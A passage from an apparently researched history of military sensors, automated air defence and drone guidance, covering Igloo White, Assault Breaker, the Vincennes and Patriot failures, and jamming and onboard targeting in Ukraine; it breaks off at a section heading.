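Some of the supplies that failed to arrive had gone into depots or fed the people working on the trail, rather than being destroyed by bombs. George Keegan, the Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968 and 1969, later judged that bombing had impeded at most 10 to 15 per cent of the enemy's supply effort.

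Even the lowest figure in the table does not show that the campaign was working, because the enemy needed so little that aircraft could have destroyed most of the cargo without stopping the war. About 60,000 tons entered Laos in the 1970–71 season. If 12 per cent got through over six months, enemy forces in South Vietnam received nearly 40 tons a day. Two years earlier, the Seventh Air Force's analysts had thought 43 tons a day was enough for normal fighting. At Momyer's 25 per cent, those forces would have received more than 80 tons a day.

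The sensors could also make the campaign look more successful as the enemy adapted. In a hypothetical example, 100 trucks set out and aircraft destroy 20 of them. Of the 80 that get through, 30 use a road without sensors, so the sensors near the border record 50 arrivals and the analysts conclude that half the trucks were stopped. The next year, 100 trucks set out again and aircraft destroy 20, but road crews have extended the hidden road and 60 trucks use it. The sensors record only 20 arrivals, so the apparent success rate rises from 50 to 80 per cent. The same problem arises whenever a system measures its results with the sensors it uses to find targets, because it cannot count the targets those sensors miss.

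The CIA rejected what it called a "numbers game" and proposed judging the bombing by what the enemy did in South Vietnam. Like Weaver's "military worth", this standard measured the weapon by its effect on the war. North Vietnamese forces there could still fight when they chose, so the CIA concluded that the bombing at most inconvenienced them. This measure was ambiguous too, because a quiet season could mean that the enemy was either short of supplies or waiting for the Americans to leave. Momyer considered the quiet spring of 1971 proof of success.

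In March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks, artillery and large stocks of supplies, many of which the sensors had missed. C. V. Sturdevant, an Air Force analyst, told his commander that the sensors had covered only part of the road system. Herman Gilster, another analyst, later suggested that the bombing might have prompted the invasion by running down North Vietnamese stocks in the South. Nobody can rule that out, but prompting an invasion would be a poor result for a network that had cost more than $2 billion to set up, including its guided bombs and aircraft modifications, and about $200 million a year to run.

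### Striking behind the front in Europe

In central Europe, the American problem was the number of Soviet tanks. Soviet doctrine called for armoured divisions to attack in successive waves, or echelons, so that fresh troops could move through gaps made by the first attack. NATO wanted to hit the later waves before they reached the front, without using nuclear weapons. In 1978 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called Assault Breaker for this purpose. DARPA's *Assault Breaker* describes it as a four-year effort to combine radars, electro-optical sensors, data processors and other technologies for guided weapons.

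In the planned attack, an aircraft flying behind NATO's lines would use radar to detect enemy vehicles moving far behind the front. A control centre on the ground would choose a column and launch a missile at it. The radar would keep following the column and send corrections to the missile in flight. The missile would then release submunitions above the column. These small weapons would use their own sensors to search for tanks and would strike the thin armour on top.

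If a tank column drives at 20 kilometres an hour and the missile arrives six minutes after the last radar report, the tanks will have moved two kilometres. Corrections in flight reduce that error, as they did for SAGE's fighters, and the submunitions can correct the rest if it is small enough. The designers still had to assume that the radar could distinguish tanks from other traffic, and that the submunitions would not dive at burning wrecks or decoys. In a trial in New Mexico in late 1982, five submunitions hit five tanks, but the tanks were stationary and nobody was trying to hide or protect them.

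NATO and US Army doctrine changed at about the same time. The US Army's 1982 field manual introduced AirLand Battle, a doctrine of fighting the enemy's front line and rear forces together. In 1984 NATO adopted Follow-on Forces Attack, which War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy* describes as a plan to delay, disrupt and destroy the Warsaw Pact's rear echelons. Commanders needed better radars and missiles to carry out these doctrines at long range, but both would be much less useful if the enemy did not arrive in waves. The Soviet army could have put more divisions in the first wave. It was also reviving an older idea, the operational manoeuvre group, an armoured force that would break through early and mix with NATO's defenders, where missile strikes would endanger both sides.

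Soviet officers used the term "reconnaissance-strike complex" for a network that joined sensors, computers and long-range guided weapons closely enough to hit a target soon after finding it. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet general staff, argued that such systems could make conventional weapons nearly as effective as nuclear ones. He was making a forecast about equipment that had never been used in battle, and he was also pressing his government to spend more on military technology.

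DARPA lists the JSTARS radar aircraft and the Army Tactical Missile System among the results of the programme. US forces used both in the 1991 Gulf War, but the missiles they fired carried unguided bomblets instead of submunitions that homed in on tanks.

### A revolution in military affairs

Andrew Marshall ran the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that compared the long-term military strength of the United States and its rivals. He thought the Soviet writers had noticed something important and asked Andrew Krepinevich, an army officer on his staff, to assess it. Krepinevich finished his study in 1992 and published a shorter article, *Cavalry to Computer*, in 1994.

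Krepinevich argued that a military revolution has four parts. New technology appears, and armed forces build it into a significant number of weapons and other systems, invent new ways of operating, and reorganise to suit. Fighting power rises dramatically, often tenfold or more, only when all four are combined. People came to call this kind of change a "revolution in military affairs". His best-known example is the German victory over France in 1940. The French and British had about as many tanks, and many of them were as good, but the Germans had concentrated theirs in armoured divisions, given them radios and trained them to work with aircraft.

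This theory explains why buying a new weapon may achieve little, but it is mainly about the side that innovates. Igloo White had new technology, new methods of attack and a new organisation to run them, yet the North Vietnamese kept their supplies moving. The Americans may have chosen the wrong operational concept, as a defender of the theory could argue, but the theory is hard to test if every failure is taken to show that the concept was wrong.

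The political scientist Stephen Biddle gave more weight to how the target behaves. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) and *Military Power* (2004), he argued that firepower had become so deadly by the First World War that troops could survive it only by using cover, spreading out, moving in small groups while others fire to suppress the enemy, and combining infantry, tanks and artillery. Defenders also need depth and reserves. Biddle called these methods the "modern system" of force employment. In his account, as weapons improve, an army that has not mastered these methods suffers increasingly heavy losses, while one that has is fairly well protected.

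Biddle therefore thought technology mattered most against an enemy who left his forces exposed. He warned against paying for new systems by cutting the training and ground forces that made the old methods work, while Marshall and Krepinevich wanted the armed forces to experiment with new concepts and organisations before a rival did.

### The Gulf War as a test

In early 1991 an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Biddle calculated that about 240 of the coalition's 795,000 troops were killed, or fewer than one in 3,000. That rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in its quick victory of 1967.

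One episode from 1991 fits Marshall and Krepinevich's account well. Iraqi crews had dug their tanks into the sand to protect them from bombing. American F-111 crews noticed that the tanks and the sand cooled at different rates after sunset, so the tanks stood out on their infrared screens. The crews began destroying them one at a time with laser-guided bombs. F-4s with one type of laser equipment had already dropped 1,317 such bombs on trucks, guns and other targets in Laos in 1971–72, according to Nalty. Using them this way was new in 1991, and it worked partly because the desert had no jungle to hide the targets.

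Biddle pointed out that thousands of Iraqi armoured vehicles survived the bombing and that hundreds fought back. On 26 February, at 73 Easting, one American cavalry troop destroyed about 28 tanks in 23 minutes without losing a vehicle. A sandstorm kept most aircraft away, so air power cannot explain the result. The Americans had thermal sights that worked through the blowing sand. But the Iraqis had also piled sand around their tanks above ground, which showed where they were and could not stop a tank shell. They had no outposts to warn them of an attack. Elsewhere in the war, US Marines with much older tanks also suffered few losses.

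Biddle used computer simulations of 73 Easting to separate the causes. In the simulations, American losses rose sharply if he corrected the Iraqis' mistakes, and also if he took away the Americans' most advanced equipment. He concluded that superior technology and Iraqi errors had multiplied each other's effects. The war alone could not have shown this, because the coalition was ahead in both equipment and skill. But the simulations' results depended on the rules programmers had written for how tanks detect targets, shoot and move.

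During the Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted the mobile launchers from which Iraq fired about 90 Scud missiles, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. American Patriot batteries tried to intercept many of the missiles. The Iraqi crews hid their launchers, usually fired at night, drove away within minutes and set out decoys. Coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, but the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), an official study, found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any.

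The coalition used some of the same aircraft and guided bombs against the launchers as against the buried tanks. The launchers were harder to find because they were far fewer and more scattered, but their crews' behaviour explains much of the difference in results, which supports Biddle. Marshall and Krepinevich could answer that the coalition did not yet have a network fast enough for it to strike a launcher before it moved, and they had described the war as only an early glimpse of a revolution. Biddle's account better explains why the Scud launchers remained difficult targets, though theirs better explains how buried tanks became easy ones.

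In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslav forces in Kosovo, who dispersed, hid their vehicles and built decoys. NATO's review that September counted hits on 93 tanks. *Newsweek* reported the following year that American investigators on the ground had found 14 wrecked tanks. As in Laos, the defenders may have removed some of the wrecks before the investigators arrived.

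## Automated air defence and its failures, 1980 to 2005

The attackers' main difficulty in Iraq and Kosovo was finding hidden targets, whereas a warship or missile battery under attack has very little time to respond to an incoming missile. If a missile flying just above the waves at 600 miles an hour appears over a ship's horizon 15 miles away, the crew has 90 seconds to detect it, identify it and shoot it down. At 1,500 miles an hour they have 36 seconds, and they may have to deal with several missiles in that time.

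The US Navy was worried about Soviet anti-ship missiles when it developed Aegis, which links a ship's radar, computers and missile launchers. According to NAVSEA, the command that builds and equips the Navy's ships, Aegis cuts the time between detection and firing to seconds. NAVSEA also says the first Aegis cruiser, the Ticonderoga, helped direct thousands of air intercepts off Lebanon in 1983.

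### Tactical decisions as machine settings

Aegis operators decide much of the system's response before an attack begins. They type "doctrine statements" into a console to set the limits within which the computer reacts. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for ship manuals, describes crews inserting doctrine by hand "to adjust and select automated system reactions".

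In a simplified, invented example, a statement might set the computer to engage any object that is within 20 miles, below 1,000 feet, closing at more than 500 miles an hour and not identified as friendly. A captain might widen those limits in mid-ocean during a war. Near a busy airport, he might narrow them or have the computer only alert him. He makes these tactical judgements in advance, using what he knows at the time, so the settings, like the corrections on a rangekeeper, help only in situations that someone has foreseen.

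The crew also chooses how much to leave to the machine. The modes differ most in what happens if the operator does nothing:

| Mode | What the machine does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the tracks, and leaves a person to match weapons to threats | No shot |
| Semi-automatic | Recommends an engagement and waits for approval | No shot |
| Automatic, with supervision | Chooses a target and fires unless a person stops it | It fires |

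A Navy training slide in the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapon Posture 1* leaves automatic tracking and firing to the commander's discretion.

The US Army's Patriot, a mobile battery of radar and missiles that entered service in 1984, had semi-automatic and automatic modes. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts how he asked an engineer at the main contractor where the rules for the automatic mode came from. The engineer said his company had adapted them from Safeguard, a short-lived American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was designed to operate at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where speed mattered far more than the risk of hitting something harmless. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among friendly and civilian aircraft.

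The Army recognised this difference at first and told crews not to use the automatic mode. But from 1988 it upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly for a person to manage each step.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Captain Will Rogers gave the order to fire, relying on what his crew told him about the computer's data, so the automatic mode was not the cause.

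In 1988, American warships were protecting tankers in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in 1987, killing 37 sailors, and the Stark had not fired back. The Navy then reminded its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. On the morning of 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters, and flew towards the ship. The flight lasted seven minutes, and the ship's captain, William Rogers, had less than five to decide whether to fire.

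Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The inquiry and the endorsement by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, show how far the crew's beliefs differed from the evidence:

| Question | What the crew believed | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|---|
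| Was the aircraft climbing? | Four people thought it was descending | It was climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when Rogers fired |
| What type was it? | An F-14 fighter | Aegis could not identify aircraft types |
| What identification signal did it send? | A military code that Iranian F-14s used | It sent only a code that civilian aircraft also use |
| Was it on an airline route? | Three or four miles off the centre, which seemed suspicious | It was within a corridor 20 miles wide |

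Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a radio query, and a device on the aircraft answers with a code. The operator had pointed his query at Bandar Abbas, and the equipment did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. Crowe thought the mistaken signal might have come from a military aircraft near the airfield.

The false report of a descent is harder to explain. Aegis showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, blames the way the Navy bought the software. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships off Vietnam, argued unsuccessfully for an altitude-trend indicator in the mid-1970s. He recalled that the Navy reviewed the written software requirements, then came back for one meeting of a few hours.

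Some of the crew may have read a correct altitude for the wrong aircraft. In a reconstruction by Navy captain Kristen Dotterway that Ding cites, the computer changed the airliner's track number when it merged the ship's data with another ship's. It then gave the old number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen an aircraft descending. The display would therefore have misled the crew even though the system's data was accurate, as the inquiry found.

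Crowe concluded that Aegis "performed as designed", but recommended a display showing whether a contact was ascending or descending, much as Jaffe had wanted. He doubted that the altitude error had changed the outcome. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, after the crew had labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile". The aircraft had come from a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship and did not answer warnings. Snopes notes that the crew sent those warnings on emergency frequencies but not on the air traffic control frequencies that an airliner was most likely to answer.

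Crowe was not a neutral judge, because he had announced on the day that the aircraft was diving, flying at over 500 miles an hour and outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Fogarty contradicted him on every point. Crowe mainly blamed Iran, for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it, but did not mention that the Vincennes was in Iranian waters. The captain of the nearby frigate Sides later wrote that he had judged the same aircraft no threat, so the situation did not force every commander to fire.

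The display helps to explain the final half-minute, but how the Navy used the ship explains more. Aegis was meant to give a fleet early warning. If its radar detected an aircraft 200 miles away, closing at five and a half miles a minute, a captain would have 36 minutes to identify it. Close to Bandar Abbas, a captain lost most of that time, and every departing airliner could look like a possible attacker. Better displays would have helped Rogers use the few minutes he had, but could not have given him more time. Crowe called the short warning time a problem of geography, but the Navy had chosen to operate there.

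### A hundred hours at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 97 other people. The Patriot battery that should have engaged it did not fire. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, traced the failure to the battery's clock.

According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), engineers designed Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. They expected a battery to operate for a few hours and then move to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in place to protect cities and bases from Scuds, which flew at about 3,750 miles an hour. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

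Its computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count into seconds. One-tenth has no exact binary form, just as one-third has no exact decimal form, and the computer had only 24 bits in which to store it. The part it cut off was worth about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. In 100 hours the clock ticked 3.6 million times, so the error grew to

100 × 3,600 × 10 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

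A third of a second mattered because of how the battery tracked missiles. When the radar first detected an object that might be a Scud, the computer predicted where a Scud would be a moment later and searched only a small window around that point. Finding the object there confirmed that it was a Scud. The clock error put the window in the wrong place:

| Hours running | Clock error | Shift of the window | Shift as a share of the window |
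|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 s | 330 m | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m | 250% |

GAO gives the times and distances, and says that Patriot lost its target once the shift reached 50 per cent. The last two percentages follow from the same proportion. The distances imply a Scud flying at about 2,000 metres a second, somewhat faster than the 3,750 miles an hour GAO quotes elsewhere. At the slower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still far outside the window.

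The same error in two successive clock readings should cancel when the computer subtracts one from the other. The computer scientist Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that it did not cancel because programmers had added a more accurate conversion to only some parts of the software. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one.

The Army had learned of the problem two weeks earlier. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had refused to do in case the recorders shut the system down. On 11 February the Israelis reported that the shift reached 20 per cent after eight hours of operation. The error grew steadily with time, so the Patriot project office could have worked out that the battery would fail after about 20 hours. Nobody there did the calculation, because officials assumed that other users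 did not run their systems for so long.

They fixed the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, crews could have reset the clock by switching the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

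Ding uses Dhahran as an example of what happens when contractors are too far removed from users. GAO's account only partly supports this. The programmers changed Patriot's software six times during the conflict and had the clock correction ready five days after the Israeli report. It would have been more useful to tell crews how many hours they could safely run the system, which the office could have done by message. The rounding error was a design fault, but it would have done little harm if crews had used Patriot as its designers intended. The mismatch between design and use therefore explains this failure better than either does alone. It also explains the failure better than training does, since nobody had told the crew what to do.

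A correct clock would have given the battery a chance to shoot, but it might not have saved the barracks, because the battery's interceptors could have missed. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) describes a long public dispute between the Army's studies of Patriot's performance and an analysis by two scientists at MIT. One of the two, Theodore Postol, told Congress in 1992 that film of the interceptions indicated a high rate of misses.

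### Patriot and friendly aircraft in 2003

After the 1991 war, the Army was confident in Patriot's automatic mode. According to Hawley, it then trained operators less and staffed the batteries with less experienced crews.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot did well at its main job, defending against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable one. The missiles caused no damage or deaths. The report summarised in *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) gave a less favourable assessment, because the targets were slower and easier than Scuds, and Patriot could not handle Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The Board agreed that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow, but thought their short range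 made them somewhat demanding.

Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. It was not assigned to engage aircraft, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars as the Harpy does.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began to descend, Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery queried the Tornado's IFF and received no answer. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired on the aircraft.

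The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributory causes. The Patriot computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered types from all over the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The battery could not check the simpler code that all coalition aircraft used because nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio link through a neighbouring battery. The planners who set the Tornado's route home had not taken the Patriots' positions into account.

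The crew followed the rules of engagement. They had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had practised against generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. The inquiry judged that if they had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed its path and Patriot would have reclassified it. But waiting would have put their lives at risk if the computer was right.

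Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot believed the battery was Iraqi and fired at it. Nobody was hurt.

Commanders had tried to give themselves a chance to check targets before Patriot fired. They left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April, Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, an error Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so one fired as soon as its launcher was ready. The interceptor's seeker found an American F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft. The Register (2004)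 names the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White. The radar at Thule had also reported a nonexistent missile in 1960, but that system was not connected to a weapon.

The Army's inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crew had done what the Army trained them to do. The standby procedure was a reasonable attempt to return the decision to fire to a person, but the software did not distinguish between getting ready and firing, so a person could approve a launch without knowing it.

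### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Board called Patriot's operating methods, displays and software "a poor match" for the war. They were largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot dealt with nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Patriot engaged 11 targets in the air, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were friendly, although two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 flights is an error rate of only about one in 20,000. If Patriot had faced 500 missiles and 500 friendly flights, the same error rate per flight would probably have led to no friendly aircraft being shot down. The software could have been equally accurate in both wars, but a warning would have been much less reliable in the one that Patriot actually fought. The calculation is rough, because many of the 41,000 flights never came near a battery and others passed several.

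This mismatch explains more of the 2003 shootdowns than poor training does, although poor training made it worse. Before the war, the Army could have narrowed the definition of an anti-radiation missile, and planners could have routed aircraft away from the batteries. The Board noted that the encrypted IFF had performed badly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Ding adds that operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor covered it in training.

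Ding argues that software was developed in a fixed sequence, from written requirements to design, construction and testing, so operators tried it only when major changes had become too expensive. This accounts well for old, well-known faults, but is less helpful for the 2 April shootdown, where commanders had improvised the standby procedure only days before. As an example of a better method, he cites planning software for the 2021 airlift from Kabul, which engineers repaired with users' help within 12 hours. He accepts that a failure there would have had different consequences, such as leaving an aircraft without a refuelling tanker.

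### Supervising an automatic weapon

After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence school, asked how operators could be vigilant at the right moment in a job that was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question went to Hawley, who had reviewed the research on people and automation for the school in 1992 and warned against relying on Patriot's automatic mode.

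An operator who works a system by hand knows what it is doing because he is doing much of it himself. The supervisor of an automated system has to follow events without taking part in them, which is tiring, and people do it badly when nothing unusual happens for hours. If the machine has been right for a long time, he checks it less. He also gets less practice at the work he would have to take over. When something goes wrong, he notices it late and then has to work out what is happening before he can act.

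Hawley rejects the common belief that automation lets an army use less skilled operators, because a supervisor must understand the machine well enough to recognise when it is wrong. Patriot crews had mostly practised set drills. The British inquiry called the crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, and by the US Army's standard they were, but that standard did not prepare them to doubt the computer. American rules required "positive human control", which Hawley says often meant little more than having someone at the console.

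Hawley's evidence is mostly long experience and case studies rather than a trial comparing two groups of crews, and he is describing how events proved him right. But he limits his claim, saying that specialists can predict the kinds of error an automated system will produce, but not how many or when. His explanation does not cover Dhahran, because the operators there had no wrong engagement to stop.

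The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement, supported by changes to software, displays and training. Hawley agrees that operators should question the system, but he thinks it is unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automatic weapon reliably. He would still keep the automatic mode, because operators who insisted on approving every shot would be overwhelmed in an attack by many ballistic missiles at once, and some missiles would get through. He recommends basing trust in the system on experience in particular situations, training crews on difficult cases, and testing designs with operators while there is still time to change them.

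The Army later taught crews how to question Patriot's classifications and added more checks before firing. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer, crews still moved on before they became expert, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

The Air Force, which controlled the coalition's air defences, responded to the F/A-18's loss by forbidding Patriot crews to fire without its specific permission, even to defend themselves. This protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile could easily arrive before a crew received permission to fire. Hawley judged that the order had in effect removed Patriot from combat. The order was never tested, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

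## Drones, jamming and onboard guidance, 2014 to 2026

The pilot of an attack drone may be several miles from it and loses control of it if the enemy jams the radio link, whereas a Patriot crew in 2003 sat close to its launchers and could at least overrule the computer. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have jammed many of these links and have looked for ways to attack without them, such as letting the drone fly the last part of an attack by itself.

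The war began in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. At first both sides used drones mainly to observe. Russian crews used them to find targets for their artillery, and Ukrainian volunteers flew hobby models over the front. That autumn, international monitors reported that someone was jamming the satellite navigation of the monitors' unarmed drones.

### Tanks under netting

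After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, soldiers on both sides began fixing explosives to small racing drones. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone sees through its camera, usually with goggles, and flies it into the target. By the end of 2024, small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment, according to *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a February 2025 study from the Royal United Services Institute, a defence institute in London.

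Crews of armoured vehicles responded by keeping them out of sight. In Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), the Ukrainian tank commander Valentyn Bohdanov says that fights between tanks have become almost impossible, because drones would swarm any tank that entered an open field. His own tank stays hidden under netting. Troops on both sides also began protecting their vehicles and positions with jammers.

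### Why the radio link fails near the target

Jamming drowns out a radio signal with a stronger one on the same frequency. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in March 2025, describes two Russian methods. Portable jammers protect an area 200 to 300 metres around something valuable, and large ones with their own generators disrupt signals over much longer distances.

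A portable jammer can work at low power because it is close to the drone as the drone nears its target. The strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. Suppose that the pilot's transmitter and the jammer are equally powerful, and that the drone is 5 kilometres from the pilot and 250 metres from the jammer. The jammer's signal at the drone is then (5,000/250)² = 400 times as strong as the pilot's commands. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last few seconds, when the pilot is aiming.

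Pilots first responded by changing frequency. If the commands jump among 40 frequencies in an order the enemy does not know, the jammer has to spread its power over all of them and is only ten times as strong on each. The drone can then get about six times closer to the jammer before it loses the link. The enemy can respond with a jammer that covers more frequencies or has more power, and then the pilots need another change.

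In 2022, Russian jammers defeated the X2, a drone made by the American company Skydio, because it used fixed frequencies. Skydio had built it to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces were fighting enemies in Iraq and Afghanistan who did little jamming. The company told CSIS that it had warned of this weakness. Over the next two years, its staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times while developing a replacement, the X10D, which resists jamming and can navigate without satellites.

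Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's drone forces, said that Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones. Better coordination between units would reduce this interference without requiring a new drone.

A force can also attack the people who fly the drones or operate the jammers. By August 2025, Russian forces were using drones to search systematically for Ukrainian jamming positions and drone pilots, according to RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* describes how Russia's specialised Rubicon drone units concentrate on Ukrainian drone control centres. Killing an experienced pilot stops his drones whatever frequency they use. The risk of losing such pilots gives an army another reason to want drones that need less skill to fly.

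### Drones on a cable

A fibre-optic drone uses a thin glass cable instead of a radio link. The cable unreels behind the drone as it flies, carrying the camera's picture to the pilot and the pilot's commands to the drone as pulses of light. Jammers cannot affect these pulses, and radio detectors cannot pick them up. The picture stays clear even when the drone flies behind a hill or close to the ground, where a radio link would often fail. Wire-guided anti-tank missiles had existed since the 1950s.

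Russian forces began using these drones in 2024 and relied on them heavily in Russia's Kursk region, which Ukrainian troops had entered that August. Over the following winter, the drones repeatedly hit vehicles on the road that supplied Ukrainian troops around the town of Sudzha, and the vehicles' jammers did not stop them. Ukraine built its own versions, and both armies hung long tunnels of netting over their supply roads and hunted for the drone crews.

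The pilot of a fibre-optic drone still finds the target, decides whether to attack it, and aims. He can also break off the attack at the last moment, which a pilot whose radio link has failed cannot do. But the cable limits the drone's range and movement. If the cable weighs 100 grams per kilometre and the drone can lift 3 kilograms, a 20-kilometre reel uses two-thirds of its payload. The cable can snag on a tree or break if the drone turns sharply, and the crew must stay within the cable's length of the target.

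Designers can counter jamming by connecting the drone to its pilot with a cable instead of automating it. Whether a cable or an onboard computer is better depends on how far away the targets are, what lies between them and the crew, and how many good pilots the army has.

### Guidance for the last few hundred metres

With onboard guidance, the pilot still flies the drone to the area and finds a target on his screen. Once he marks the target, software follows that part of the picture from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it, so the drone no longer needs its link to the pilot. CSIS calls this last-mile navigation, though it usually covers much less than a mile.

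This kind of onboard guidance works against a portable jammer because the pilot can mark the target before the drone reaches the jammed area. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers its last 500 metres in 20 seconds. A jammer with a radius of 300 metres may cut the link for the final 12 seconds, but the pilot has already marked the target by then. A jammer with a much longer range could break the link before the pilot found the target, and the guidance would not help.

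Onboard guidance is useful even where nobody is jamming. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds in the signal between drone and pilot, during which a truck driving at 36 kilometres an hour moves 20 to 30 metres. Onboard software reacts without that delay and also reduces the skill a pilot needs. FPV drones are hard to fly, but soldiers can learn to use one with automatic guidance in half an hour to a day.

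A drone with onboard guidance can correct its course when the target turns, as the fighters that SAGE directed could, so the driver of a targeted vehicle gains little by swerving. Hiding works better, because the software needs the target to stay in view and look different from its surroundings. As with the homing torpedo of 1943, the defender has to confuse the sensor or destroy the weapon.

Both armies use inflatable tanks, dummy guns and camouflage to deceive each other. CSIS credits AI software with recognising some decoys that fool people, but it also lists decoys among the most pressing problems for such software. Both can be true if the advantage keeps shifting between the two sides. Engineers retrain the software on recent pictures, the enemy makes better decoys, and the engineers need new pictures.

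Some systems also help to find the target. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, now without an operator"), a 2026 Ukrainian report for Radio Liberty, Мартищенко quotes a soldier who was delighted that the software could spot a target a kilometre away and draw a square round it when he might not see it at all. The soldier still approves the attack, but he may be unable to check the target that the software has found.

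The drone can also search for a target after losing its link. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian news report from 2026, an expert said that an operator could guide the drone to the right area, where it would look for the target by itself. He warned that an error on a long flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians. The old American rule for weapons that lose their link would allow a drone to finish attacking a target a person had marked, but not to look for a new one.

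| Response to jamming | What the person still does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Change frequencies | Finds, chooses and aims | Lasts only until the enemy's jammers catch up |
| Use a fibre-optic cable | Finds, chooses and aims | Limits range, load and movement |
| Guide the final approach on board | Finds and chooses | May follow the wrong object, and nobody can call it off without a link |
| Search on board after losing the link | Chooses an area and a type of target | May find friendly troops or civilians |
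| Destroy the jammer | Finds, chooses and aims | Requires finding the jammer first |

An army can also depend less on any one drone by using other weapons alongside it. In RUSI's 2026 interview *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, the speaker attributes some of Ukraine's recent success to better use of drones, but much more to combining them better with infantry and artillery.

### How much onboard guidance helps

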